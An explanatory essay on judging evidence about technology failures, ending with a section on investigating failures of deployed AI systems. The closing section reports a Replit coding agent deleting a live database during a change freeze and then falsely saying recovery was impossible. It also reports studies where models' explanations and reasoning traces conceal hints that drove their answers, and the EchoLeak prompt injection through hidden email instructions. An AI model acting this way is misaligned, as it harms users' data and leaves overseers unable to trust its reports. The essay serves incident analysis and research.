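Fatal airline crashes are too rare to show a trend over a year or two. Researchers at a partly Boeing-funded centre at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University used ten years of data in GOOD's *Compared to driving, flying is extraordinarily safe* because a single year would not have given a stable estimate. They counted 73 deaths from 2016 through 2025, most of which must have come from the Potomac collision. Worldwide figures are erratic too. A crash at Muan, South Korea, on December 29 caused 179 of the 275 deaths in 2024. Cirium's *Airline Safety Review 2024* (2025)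 notes that its headline would probably have called 2024 another good year if the crash had happened three days later.

Before the Potomac collision, US airlines had gone almost 16 years without a major fatal crash. If such a crash happens once in 16 years on average, the chance of at least one in a 22-month period is about 11 percent. If the danger had doubled, the chance would be about 20 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore a little under 2, so the collision is only weak evidence that flying has become more dangerous. Even this ratio overstates the evidence, because the 22 months begin in the month of the collision.

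Close calls are useful here because there are more of them. In the NPR interview *Pilot and journalist says fault lines beginning to show*, Fallows said that the most serious runway incursions had been increasing for a year and a half, while Daleo wrote that their severity had declined in recent years. Both can cite the same column of the table, where the number doubled from 7 in 2024 to 14 in 2025 but remained well below the 22 of 2023. Trade publications also reported opposite trends. NBAA (2025), the business aviation association, reported that the rate of serious incursions fell 69 percent from 2023 to 2024, and a year later Ryan's headline was about a 44 percent jump.

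These numbers are also small. If the risk had been the same in 2024 and 2025, a split of the 21 serious incursions at least as uneven as 7 and 14 would still occur by chance about one time in five. The drop from 22 to 7 is harder to explain by chance, because a split at least that uneven would occur less than one time in a hundred. Probably 2024 was an unusually good year and 2025 was nearer to normal, though still better than the four years before 2024.

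So the counts give little support to Fallows's claim about the rate of accidents and close calls. They don't refute his more cautious claim that the foundations may be cracking, which he bases largely on old equipment, a shortage of air traffic controllers and the loss of advisory committees. The day after his article appeared, a ground stop halted flights nationwide, and NPR called the article "extremely prescient". But the table doesn't include ground stops, because they are neither accidents nor runway incursions.

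Runway incursions also could not have revealed the risk of the Potomac collision, which happened in the air. The relevant close calls were between helicopters and airliners near the airport. NTSB investigators found that the Army and the FAA had not been sharing all their safety data, according to Manila Bulletin's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026). UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026) reports that a National Academies review in November 2026 concluded that the two had not done enough to identify and address recurring collision risks before the disaster.

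## Checking general histories and headline failure rates

Fallows and the NTSB argued about official figures that anyone could look up. Many of the best-known claims about technology failure are harder to check, because people have copied them from one article to the next and left out the sample, the definitions and the doubts. A reader can often recover these in five steps:

1. Find the first source. Follow the citations back to whoever collected the data or saw the event, and read what they wrote.
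2. Recover the sample. Find out how many cases it contained and how the researchers picked them.
3. Recover the definition of failure, and check what the percentage is a percentage of.
4. Ask who sells the remedy, both among those who first made the claim and among those who repeat it.
5. Look for a first-hand account that the summary contradicts.

Sometimes a claim can't be traced past the first source checked. It may still be true, but a hundred people repeating it adds no evidence if they copied it from each other.

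### The nine contracts of 1979

In the usual history of software, powerful new computers overwhelmed programmers in the 1960s, and software engineering was the remedy for the resulting crisis. The historian Haigh (2010) re-examined this story in *Crisis, What Crisis* and noted that a less famous conference, held in Rome in 1969 to agree on what the new discipline should cover, ended in acrimony.

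People who believed in the crisis often cited a study by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the federal government for Congress. The study seemed to show that less than 2 percent of the money spent on software bought something usable as delivered.

The first source is GAO's *Contracting For Computer Software Development* (1979). The 2 percent figure comes from nine contracts worth $6.8 million in total. Agencies spent $3.2 million on software they received but never used successfully, and $1.95 million on software they never received. Only $119,000 went to software that worked as delivered. GAO warned twice that the nine contracts were not representative, because some had come to its attention as failures.

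GAO also surveyed a wider sample of 163 contractors and 113 federal officials with experience of such contracts. About 78 percent of the officials said that agencies very rarely or never paid for software and then didn't use it. This happened in five of GAO's nine cases. The officials may have judged contracts managed by people like them too kindly, but half of them said that cost overruns were fairly or very common.

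People quoting the figures soon dropped the caveat. Foster (1992), in *Re: Software costs revisited?*, answered a question on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The questioner had taken GAO's figures from a 1986 book by Brad Cox, who used them to argue for object-oriented programming, a way of organising programs. Foster, who worked at British Telecom's laboratories and had a copy of GAO's report, pointed out that somebody had swapped the two largest figures. He had heard the numbers quoted in support of most new ideas. GAO itself had mainly recommended better contracts and closer supervision.

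Glass (1994) wrote in *The Research Crisis*, an essay set in 2020, that most researchers had apparently copied the figures from each other until one of them, Bruce Blum, read the study. But Glass wrongly wrote that GAO had examined only projects in trouble. GAO said this of only some of its nine cases, and one was a success. Debunkings therefore also need to be checked against the original source.

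### The Standish Group's 189 percent

The Standish Group, an American research company, published its first CHAOS report on software projects in 1994. The report classed 16 percent of projects as successful, 53 percent as "challenged" (late, over budget or short of promised features) and 31 percent as failed. Its most quoted figure was an average cost overrun of 189 percent.

Jørgensen and Moløkken, two Norwegian researchers who had used the 189 percent figure uncritically in their own work, later tried to find out what it meant. They reported in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* that Standish had described it in three incompatible ways: as the overrun on challenged projects, as the overrun on challenged and cancelled projects together, and as the final cost as a percentage of the estimate. On the last reading, the overrun is only 89 percent, which is roughly what the researchers got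 when they recalculated the average from Standish's own breakdown. A project budgeted at $1 million would cost $2.89 million if the figure is the overrun, but $1.89 million if it is the final cost as a percentage of the estimate. In a sample of 50 web documents, half used the higher reading and half the lower. Only 6 percent pointed out that the average covered challenged projects alone.

The sample is also doubtful. According to a later edition of the report, Standish contacted a random sample of executives and asked them "to share failure stories". Choosing executives at random would not make the projects they described a random sample. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how Standish had selected its projects, the company answered that telling them would be like giving away its business for free.

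Three surveys from 1984 to 1992 had found average overruns of 33 or 34 percent. Unlike Standish's 89 percent, these averages included successful projects, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But counting Standish's successful projects as having no overrun lowers its figure only to about 68 percent, still twice as high as in the other surveys. Overruns were still a real problem. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, found that 60 to 80 percent of projects went over their planned effort or schedule.

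Standish's average fell to 142 percent in 1996 and 69 percent in 1998. Jørgensen and Moløkken suspected that its samples had become more representative. According to InfoQ, Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, said that the declines had worried the company too, and that it held back the 1996 survey while it investigated. He attributed the declines to changes in the software business.

In 2010 Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef, of VU University Amsterdam, criticised Standish's definition of success, which compared projects with their original estimates and penalised only overruns. Under this definition, if a company's estimates were too low as often as too high, half its projects would go over budget and could not count as successes. A company that padded every estimate would do much better. Eveleens and Verhoef applied the definitions to more than 1,200 projects and found that an organisation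 with heavily padded forecasts scored higher than one whose forecasts were far more accurate.

The exaggerated figure also made bad projects look acceptable. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a project that cost about two and a half times its estimate. According to a report on its performance, this was not so bad, since the industry average was worse.

### The 95 percent of AI pilots

In August 2025 newspapers and websites reported that, according to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 95 percent of companies' pilot projects with generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code) were failing. The source was *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, an MIT project on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that when the story spread, readers had to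 request the report through an online form.

Challapally and colleagues interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly disclosed projects. Fortune (2025), whose article spread the claim, instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, although it had spoken to the lead author.

The 95 percent comes from a chart that shows how many organisations had reached each stage. The last column here is simple division:

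| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Successes as a share of pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Custom or task-specific AI | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The 95 percent failure rate includes the 80 percent of organisations that had never piloted a custom tool. As Wiblin points out, about a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. Challapally and colleagues calculated a success rate per pilot of about 83 percent for the chatbots, but for custom tools they counted successes as a share of all organisations. Elsewhere they also apply the 5 percent success rate to pilots and to tools.

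A tool counted as successful only if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that broke even would not have counted, but according to the summary, 95 percent of organisations got "zero return".

Penn (2025), in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure Are...*, defends the study and blames readers who overlooked its six-month observation period. The period matters because Challapally and colleagues also found that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use. A typical large company that started a pilot in January 2025 could not have succeeded by the time the research ended in June.

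The critics also went too far in places. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) claimed that the report contained no data behind the 95 percent, but the report does include the chart. Wiblin's 25 percent is very uncertain. He thinks the chart is based on the 52 interviews, which would mean that about ten organisations ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. If three of ten succeeded, the true rate could be from about 7 to 65 percent.

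Challapally and colleagues had an interest in their report's conclusion. They wrote that the main obstacle was AI tools that don't learn or remember, and that tools from outside partners succeeded twice as often as those a company built itself. Wiblin says that all four were developing or selling AI agents, and that they recommended NANDA as a solution. The only reviewer they name is one of the four people on the cover. Their survey also fits their diagnosis badly. Respondents rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the biggest obstacle, followed by doubts about the quality of the AI's output, yet the report dismisses model quality as a myth. Wiblin may have an interest too, since 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on the risks of powerful AI, but anyone can check his calculation.

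Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) compared the claim with two earlier surveys. Capgemini found in 2023 that 88 percent of AI pilots did not reach production, and S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42 percent of generative AI pilots. These are different outcomes, since a pilot that is still running has been neither abandoned nor put into production. Neither figure measures how many pilots paid for themselves. The safest reading of the MIT figure is that few of the organisations in a small, unrepresentative sample had a custom AI tool with a clear benefit by mid-2025.

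### The network that learned the weather

The procedure also works for stories. AI researchers have told one for decades about an army that trained a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did well on the photographs kept back for testing but failed on new ones. Somebody then noticed that all the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

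Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, collected many published versions of the tank story and searched for the original. The versions disagreed about the decade, the weather and even whether the network was trained to detect tanks or to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. He found no paper that reported the failure and nobody who had seen it, and concluded that the story was probably an urban legend. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI who told the story in 1992, had already called it a legend.

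The closest thing to a first-hand source is the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled a talk in Los Angeles in the 1960s about a network that could detect tanks in photographs. Fredkin said he suggested after the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If he remembered correctly, the story began as a question from the audience, and later tellers presented his suspicion as a finding. However, he was recalling the conversation about fifty years later, and his account reflects well on him.

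Branwen's search found no paper on the failure, but that is only moderate evidence that it never happened, since a military contractor in the 1960s might well have kept quiet about an embarrassing result. The variety of the details suggests that people were repeating and embellishing a story, and it is too unreliable to cite as an event.

### Challenger and the rule-breaking managers

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break. During the break, one manager told the head of engineering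 to put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the advice. In the usual version of the story, managers anxious about the schedule knowingly broke safety rules.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find something like this when she began her research. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), based on NASA's records and on interviews, she reported that the evidence contradicted her expectation. For example, NASA managers had repeatedly waived a launch constraint on the joints, but NASA's rules allowed waivers and the managers had followed the procedure. Engineers had first seen O-ring damage in 1981. Each time they saw more, they analysed it, decided the joint still had enough safety margin, and accepted that amount of damage on later flights. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the managers on the last evening were also following NASA's customs,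 including the custom that engineers support their objections with numbers.

The evidence linking cold to O-ring damage looked weak that evening, because gas had leaked past the O-rings on a warm flight as well as on the coldest one. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later found that people had compared only the flights with damage, which is selection on the outcome. When the commission added the undamaged flights, all four launches with the joints at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of twenty at 66°F or above.

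Charles Perrow, who had developed the idea of normal accidents, objected that Vaughan had substituted culture for power. He thought managers had overruled the engineers because they had the power to do so. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who argued against launching, likewise said NASA had intimidated his company.

Vaughan's case is stronger for the years before the launch than for the last evening, because officials wrote the waivers and flight reviews before they knew the outcome. The evidence about the managers' break comes mainly from testimony given after the deaths, when the managers had reason to make the decision sound routine and the engineers had reason to emphasise their warnings. Perrow and Vaughan may both be right, since a manager can overrule an engineer without breaking any rule.

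Vaughan's explanation gained authority after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. Shields's *The Epistemic Value of Cautionary Tales* quotes a passage in which the official investigators used her phrase "normalization of deviance" and wrote that each decision before the Challenger and Columbia accidents had seemed correct and routine by itself. But Vaughan worked for that investigation and helped write the chapter, so it does not independently confirm her explanation. People now often use the phrase to mean that an organisation got used to breaking its own rules, which is close to the story she set out to correct.

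### Simple culprits and useful tales

In 1987, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich studied how retelling affects blame. Some participants watched a recording of a person describing something he regretted, then gave their own account of it on tape. Others heard only these second-hand accounts and tended to judge the person more harshly than the first group did. The accounts included what he had done but left out some of the circumstances that helped explain it. Later experiments suggested that listeners also miss circumstances the teller does mention.

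Something similar probably happens to accounts of technology failures. "Managers ignored the engineers" is easier to remember and repeat than five years of flight reviews, and it gives the audience somebody to be angry with. A speaker who is promoting a remedy also has a reason to leave out causes the remedy would not have fixed, as with Cox and the GAO figures.

Cautionary tales can still be useful. William Shields, who spent thirty years in the nuclear industry, thinks they can help engineers notice when several unrelated weaknesses are about to combine. One of his examples is a 1998 accident at an Idaho laboratory. Someone had used a software command to disable the carbon dioxide fire system in a room where workers were about to service electrical equipment. When the workers cut the power, the control panel switched to its batteries and sent a stray pulse that released the gas without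 the usual 30-second warning. The breathing equipment was in a locked cabinet, and one worker died.

A new control panel would have fixed the stray pulse, but Shields wants engineers to ask what they would have needed to know the day before, when they could still have noticed that everyone's safety depended on one panel. He admits that people cannot acquire this foresight just by reading such stories, and he wants engineering courses to concentrate on how those involved could have seen the accident coming. Peck taught in a similar way, making students decide before they learned the outcome.

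A tale can be useful in this way even if some of it is wrong. Shields dates a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant to 1985, although the official report in his own reference list came out in 1976. The fire began when someone used a candle to look for air leaks, and the wrong date doesn't affect the lesson about candles. The tank story can likewise teach students to check what else differs between two sets of photographs, as long as the teacher calls it a legend. Anyone who needs evidence that neural networks pick up on such differences can use a documented case instead. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported that networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays could also identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and often did worse on X-rays from hospitals they had not been trained on.

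## Choosing between the two kinds of evidence and combining them

Peck, Petroski and Shields thought that engineers who study failures get better at preventing them. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, mostly by checking whether organisations perform better after their own failures.

### What researchers have measured

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked whether airlines improve more after failures with varied causes or after failures with similar ones. Their sample was 310 commercial airlines in the United States, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. Two coders sorted the causes into 23 categories and reached a kappa of 0.87 in training. Haunschild and Sullivan then measured variety with this formula:

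variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of causes that fall into category i. An accident with one cause scores 0, and one with four causes, each in a different category, scores about 1.39. For each airline, Haunschild and Sullivan averaged the scores over the previous three years, giving more weight to recent events, and compared the result with the airline's rate of accidents and incidents the following year. They allowed for the airline's size, age, profits and number of earlier events.

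Airlines whose earlier events had more varied causes had fewer accidents and incidents afterwards. An increase in variety of one standard deviation (a measure of how much the airlines differed) went with 0.88 fewer per 100,000 departures, against an average of 4.07. When Haunschild and Sullivan measured variety by pooling the causes of all an airline's recent events, an increase of one standard deviation went with 1.66 fewer.

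They think accidents with varied causes push an airline to look for deeper problems instead of blaming the pilot. One executive told them about two accidents at the same airline within a year. A pilot had taken off without de-icing, and a maintenance crew had forgotten to put covers back on the engines, which then lost their oil. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline investigated both and realised that the pilot and the crew had been hurrying to keep flights on time.

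However, variety among the pooled accidents seemed to help mainly specialist airlines, which flew few types of aircraft. The largest carriers did not benefit from it. The study was observational, so another difference between the airlines may explain the result. The variety score also depends on how far the NTSB's investigators took their inquiries.

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, compared how past failures and past successes affected organisations that launch rockets into orbit. The organisations learned more from failures. They also lost knowledge gained from success more quickly than knowledge gained from failure, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Rocket launches suit this kind of study because failures are hard to conceal. But a failed launch often leads to an investigation,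 which makes it hard to separate the effect of failing from the effect of reconstructing the failure afterwards. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia, for example, investigators went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

Studies of debriefs come closer to testing reconstruction itself. In a debrief, people use more than one source of information to work out what happened in an event they took part in, with the aim of improving rather than punishing anyone. In 2013 Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from 31 studies of debriefs. On average, people and teams that held debriefs outperformed those that didn't by 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. A typical session took only 18 minutes.

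Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call the effect of 0.67 an improvement of about 25 percent, but that figure seems to describe a change in rank. An effect of this size would put the average participant who had a debrief ahead of about 75 percent of those who didn't, instead of 50 percent, and the other percentages in their article match the same conversion. Performance itself may have risen by much more or much less than a quarter.

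Forty of the 46 samples came from simulations, and many of the studies did not assign people to debriefs at random. The effect was 1.07 when somebody rated performance and 0.58 when researchers measured it objectively. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli worked for a consulting firm, which may gain if more organisations want debriefs. ACU, an Australian university, gives a 31-study meta-analysis, apparently this one, a modest quality rating because its studies varied in quality and their results differed widely.

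None of this research compares people who read a detailed reconstruction with people who read a summary of many failures. The airlines and launch organisations had failures themselves or watched others in their industry fail, and reading about an event is different from taking part in a debrief. No published experiment seems to have made the comparison, so nobody can say from measurements which kind of reading prevents more failures. A researcher could compare them by randomly giving engineering teams one kind of account or the other, then asking every team to find the faults in the same new design.

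### Vivid cases and the warnings that come with them

In 1980 the psychologists Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett tested how a single case affects what people believe about a whole group. They gave people a story about a woman on welfare. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, they told some readers that she was typical of welfare recipients and others that she was atypical. The story gave readers a worse opinion of welfare recipients in general, even when they had been told that she was atypical. A second experiment, with a filmed interview of a supposed prison guard, had a similar result.

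Figures can have the opposite problem. Nisbett and Eugene Borgida had earlier told students that most participants in an experiment did not help a stranger who seemed to be having a seizure. This barely changed the students' predictions about individual participants. But when students learned that two pleasant-looking participants had not helped, they concluded that most hadn't.

These experiments tested opinions about people, and engineers may be more careful when they judge machines. Still, investigators can't count on the words "this case may not be typical" to undo the impression a striking reconstruction makes. It is probably better to include a number with the case, such as how many similar machines have run without this failure. Readers can also write down how common they think the failure is before they read about it, so they notice if one story changes their estimate.

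### Averages with a long tail

Bent Flyvbjerg, who had defended single cases in 2006, later published one of the best-known counts of troubled computer projects. In 2011 he and Alexander Budzier reported in *Harvard Business Review* that 1,471 IT projects had gone over budget by 27 percent on average. But one in six went over budget by 200 percent on average, and these projects also took almost 70 percent longer than planned.

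The average overrun of 27 percent describes the projects poorly. If a sixth of them went over budget by 200 percent, they added about 33 points to that average, so the other five sixths must have finished about 8 percent under budget on average. A company that set aside an extra 27 percent for each project would usually have money left over, but about one time in six it might be in serious trouble.

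A small sample of projects may include no disasters. If each project has a one in six chance of disaster, a company with ten projects has about a 16 percent chance of having none, and may conclude that it is good at budgeting. A report of an average overrun should therefore also give the median and the share of projects that went over budget by some ruinous amount. To find out why those projects went so wrong, somebody has to reconstruct a few of them.

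### Matching the evidence to the question

Which kind of evidence to use depends mainly on what the reader wants to know. This table adds three questions to the four from the Therac-25 case.

| Question | Evidence to start with | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| How did this failure happen? | A case reconstruction | Tests on the same or similar equipment |
| Can this kind of failure happen at all? | One well-documented case or a repeatable test | A search for near misses |
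| How often does it happen? | A count divided by exposure | A second list, to estimate unreported failures |
| How bad can it get? | The full range of outcomes | Reconstructions of the worst cases |
| Does some factor make it more likely? | A comparison of failures and successes | A reconstruction that shows how the factor does harm |
| Will a remedy work? | A reconstruction that shows where the remedy would act | Failure rates with and without the remedy |
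| What caused a failure that left few records? | The shares of different causes in similar failures | Whatever evidence the case offers |

People often have to act before they have everything listed in the last column. A hospital that sees one repeatable overdose should switch the machine off without waiting to learn how often overdoses happen. A regulator choosing between two safety programmes can usually wait for failure counts, and has more reason to, because money spent on a rare failure is not available for a common one.

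### Using counts to choose cases

Investigators often reconstruct the failure that got the most attention, which is rarely a good guide to the others. In 2005, the political scientist Evan Lieberman proposed a more deliberate procedure called nested analysis. He developed it for comparing countries, but it also works for machines and projects. A researcher first looks for a statistical pattern across many cases, then uses it to decide which cases to study closely. If the pattern explains the outcomes well, the researcher reconstructs cases that fit it, to check whether the supposed cause actually contributed to the outcome. If it explains them badly, the researcher also reconstructs cases that don't fit, to look for factors the pattern leaves out.

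Suppose a company has records of 200 software projects, and larger projects tend to go further over budget. Based on its size, one project was expected to go 30 percent over budget, and it went 28 percent over. Another was expected to go 25 percent over but went 250 percent over. By reconstructing the first project, which fits the pattern, the company can check whether size caused the overrun, perhaps because many teams had to wait for each other, or whether the cause was something that tends to accompany size, such as inexperienced customers.

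The company should first check whether the deviant project's budget was entered wrongly. If it wasn't, the project may reveal a cause that isn't in the records, such as a change of supplier halfway through. The company can then find out which other projects changed supplier and whether they had larger overruns. It should leave the deviant project out of this comparison, because the idea came from that project and needs to be tested on others.

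If the company can afford several reconstructions, Haunschild and Sullivan's results give some reason to choose failures that look different from each other, like the missed de-icing and the missing engine covers. The company should also reconstruct a success or two, such as a very large project that finished on budget. Successes become more useful as failures get rarer. Flight Safety Foundation (2022) makes this point about commercial aviation, where fewer accidents leave less to learn from, and recommends learning from all operations.

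### Starting from a base rate

Counts can also help to explain a single failure by providing a base rate, which is how common something is in a comparable group, before one looks at the details of the case. People tend to neglect base rates. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) had people read a personality sketch and estimate the chance that it described an engineer. People relied on how much the sketch resembled their idea of an engineer, and their estimates differed little whether they believed that 30 or 70 percent of the group were engineers.

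An investigator can avoid this by writing down the base rate first and then multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence. Suppose an online service has had 200 outages, and faulty software updates caused 30 of them. A new outage starts within ten minutes of an update. This is true of 80 percent of the outages that updates caused and 10 percent of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 8. Engineers then remove the update and the service recovers. That would happen 90 percent of the time if the update was at fault and 20 percent of the time if it wasn't, since some outages end by themselves. The ratio is 4.5. (All these numbers are invented.)

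| Evidence so far | Odds that the update caused the outage | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 30/170 = 0.18 | 15% |
| Outage followed an update | 0.18 × 8 = 1.41 | 59% |
| Service recovered without the update | 1.41 × 4.5 = 6.35 | 86% |

An investigator who ignored the base rate and started with even odds would have reached 97 percent. The base rate matters less when the evidence is very strong. If engineers can start and stop the outage by installing and removing the update, as Hager could produce the Therac-25's malfunction at will, they don't need to know how many earlier outages had the same cause.

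An investigator using this method can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose the investigator decides that the fairest comparison is with earlier outages that also followed an update within ten minutes. Updates caused 24 of those 41 outages, so the base rate is 59 percent. This matches the second row of the table because the base rate now includes the timing. If the investigator then multiplies the odds by 8 for the timing, the probability rises to 92 percent without any new evidence.

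The double-counting can also happen before the investigator starts. If the company's engineers usually blamed an update when an outage followed one, the timing helped to produce the 30 cases in the base rate, and the ratio of 8 partly measures the engineers' habit. Including the case under study among the past failures can also distort the base rate, especially when the list is short. If the list attributes one of five outages to updates and that one is the new outage, the investigator has assumed the answer.

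The aggregate count and the case study should also use the same definition of failure. Del Frate (2014), in *Failure*, mentions an investigation of car seat belts whose report described the release buttons as failed but still functioning. A base rate that includes such buttons would be a poor starting point for investigating a belt that would not open. If two reasonable comparison groups give different base rates, the investigator can calculate with both and report the range.

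A base rate also has to come from counting something. AECL put the probability that the Therac-25's computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. Someone who trusted that figure, and then found evidence ten million times more likely if the computer had selected the wrong energy than if it hadn't, would still have put the probability of a wrong energy at only one in ten thousand.

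## Reconstructing the failure of a deployed AI system

Once Fritz Hager knew which keys to press, he could reproduce the Therac-25's malfunction at will. Someone investigating a failure of a large language model (a program that generates text and, in some products, operates other software) often can't. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one partly at random, so a request that produced a harmful answer on one run can produce a harmless one on the next.

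The general procedure for reconstructing a failure still applies, but a single rerun proves little. If a failure occurs once in 100 runs, an investigator needs about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The counterfactual test also becomes a comparison of rates. Suppose an investigator suspects that a sentence in an email made an AI agent leak a file. The agent leaks the file in 12 of 200 runs with the sentence and 2 of 200 without it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap this large would occur about one time in a hundred, so the sentence probably raised the risk. But if these rates are right, about one in six of the leaks with the sentence would have happened anyway, and the investigator cannot be sure whether the original leak was one of them.

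Reruns are informative only if they use the same system, and companies often replace a model while keeping its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. An investigator therefore needs the exact version, settings and instructions in use when the failure occurred.

The operator usually has the only complete logs and may not keep them for long. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing unless the law required it. Anyone harmed by an AI system should ask the operator at once to preserve the logs, and should keep their own record of the prompts, outputs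 and times.

### Where the cause might be

These retention periods come from Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, who adapted methods for studying human error to AI agents. They sort possible causes into three groups and match each group to the records an investigator would need:

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Main records needed |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the code that connects the model to its tools (the scaffolding) | System prompts, scaffolding logs, change logs, technical documentation |
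| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent received | User prompts, the web pages and emails it processed, tool versions, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observation, understanding, decision-making or action | Reasoning traces (text the model generates on the way to an answer), responses and actions |

Reasoning traces, responses and timestamps can help with all three groups. To rerun the incident, investigators also need the model version, the random seeds and access to the system.

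The system prompt is one system factor. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A contextual factor could be a limit on database requests that stops an AI customer service agent from looking up an order, so it gives generic advice.

To illustrate cognitive errors, Ezell and colleagues describe an agent that adds payments to a website. The agent might overlook an existing page (observation), fail to allow for recurring bills (understanding), build its own form for card details when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action). "Cognitive error" refers to visible mistakes and does not imply a human-like mind. These errors result from the other two kinds of cause and immediately precede the harm. An investigator who stops at them leaves those causes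 unexamined, much like one who blames a crash on the pilot.

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that security researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Public information shows that the assistant could read the hostile email and that the scaffolding blocked neither the instructions nor the outgoing data, but not whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests or distinguished them and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the change logs for Microsoft's defences. Public incident databases rarely contain such records because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions.

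The framework produces hypotheses to test, and its groups of factors overlap. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a badly specified training goal could count as a system factor, a contextual factor or both, and they advise choosing the label that helps find a remedy.

### A model's account of itself

An investigator can also ask the model why it did something, and will usually get a fluent explanation. The model generates this explanation afterwards, in a separate computation that starts from the text of the conversation, including the answer it has already given. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) points out that nothing guarantees this computation uses whatever produced the answer. The explanation is therefore further output from the system under investigation, unlike John Dean's testimony, which contained errors but drew on his memory of conversations he had taken part in.

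Eftekharizadeh tested small, openly available models on 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each accompanied by a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested attributed them to the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent. Someone who read only the explanations would almost never have found the cause. Eftekharizadeh also examined the models' internals for signs that the explanations drew on the expert's opinion without mentioning it, but the results were inconclusive.

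A similar problem arose in a commercial product in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported online that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. According to the agent's messages, it had panicked, and rolling back to an earlier version could not recover the data. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, which disproved the claim about recovery, but nobody could test the claim about panic in the same way.

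Reasoning traces might be better evidence than later explanations, because the model generates them before the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on questions with added hints towards wrong answers, then examined 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer. Depending on the model, 39.7 to 89.9 percent of the traces acknowledged the hint. Across all models, acknowledgement was least common, at 35.5 percent, for hints claiming that the model had previously given the hinted answer.

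These figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. The overall rate was 69.7 percent when another AI model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint, and 82.6 percent with a method that first searched for keywords. For hints that cited a Stanford professor, the rates were 54 and 97 percent, respectively.

The answer shown to the user is a poorer record of a failure's cause than the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4 percent of 10,506 similar cases, models mentioned the hint in the trace but not in the answer. The reverse happened in only 0.5 percent. An outsider who has only a screenshot of the answer may therefore lack the only record of the cause.

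Planted hints are artificial, and models may do better on ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models both whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes systematically answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13 percent in one production model but was 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning on. The test detects only contradictions, so a low rate doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is faithful.

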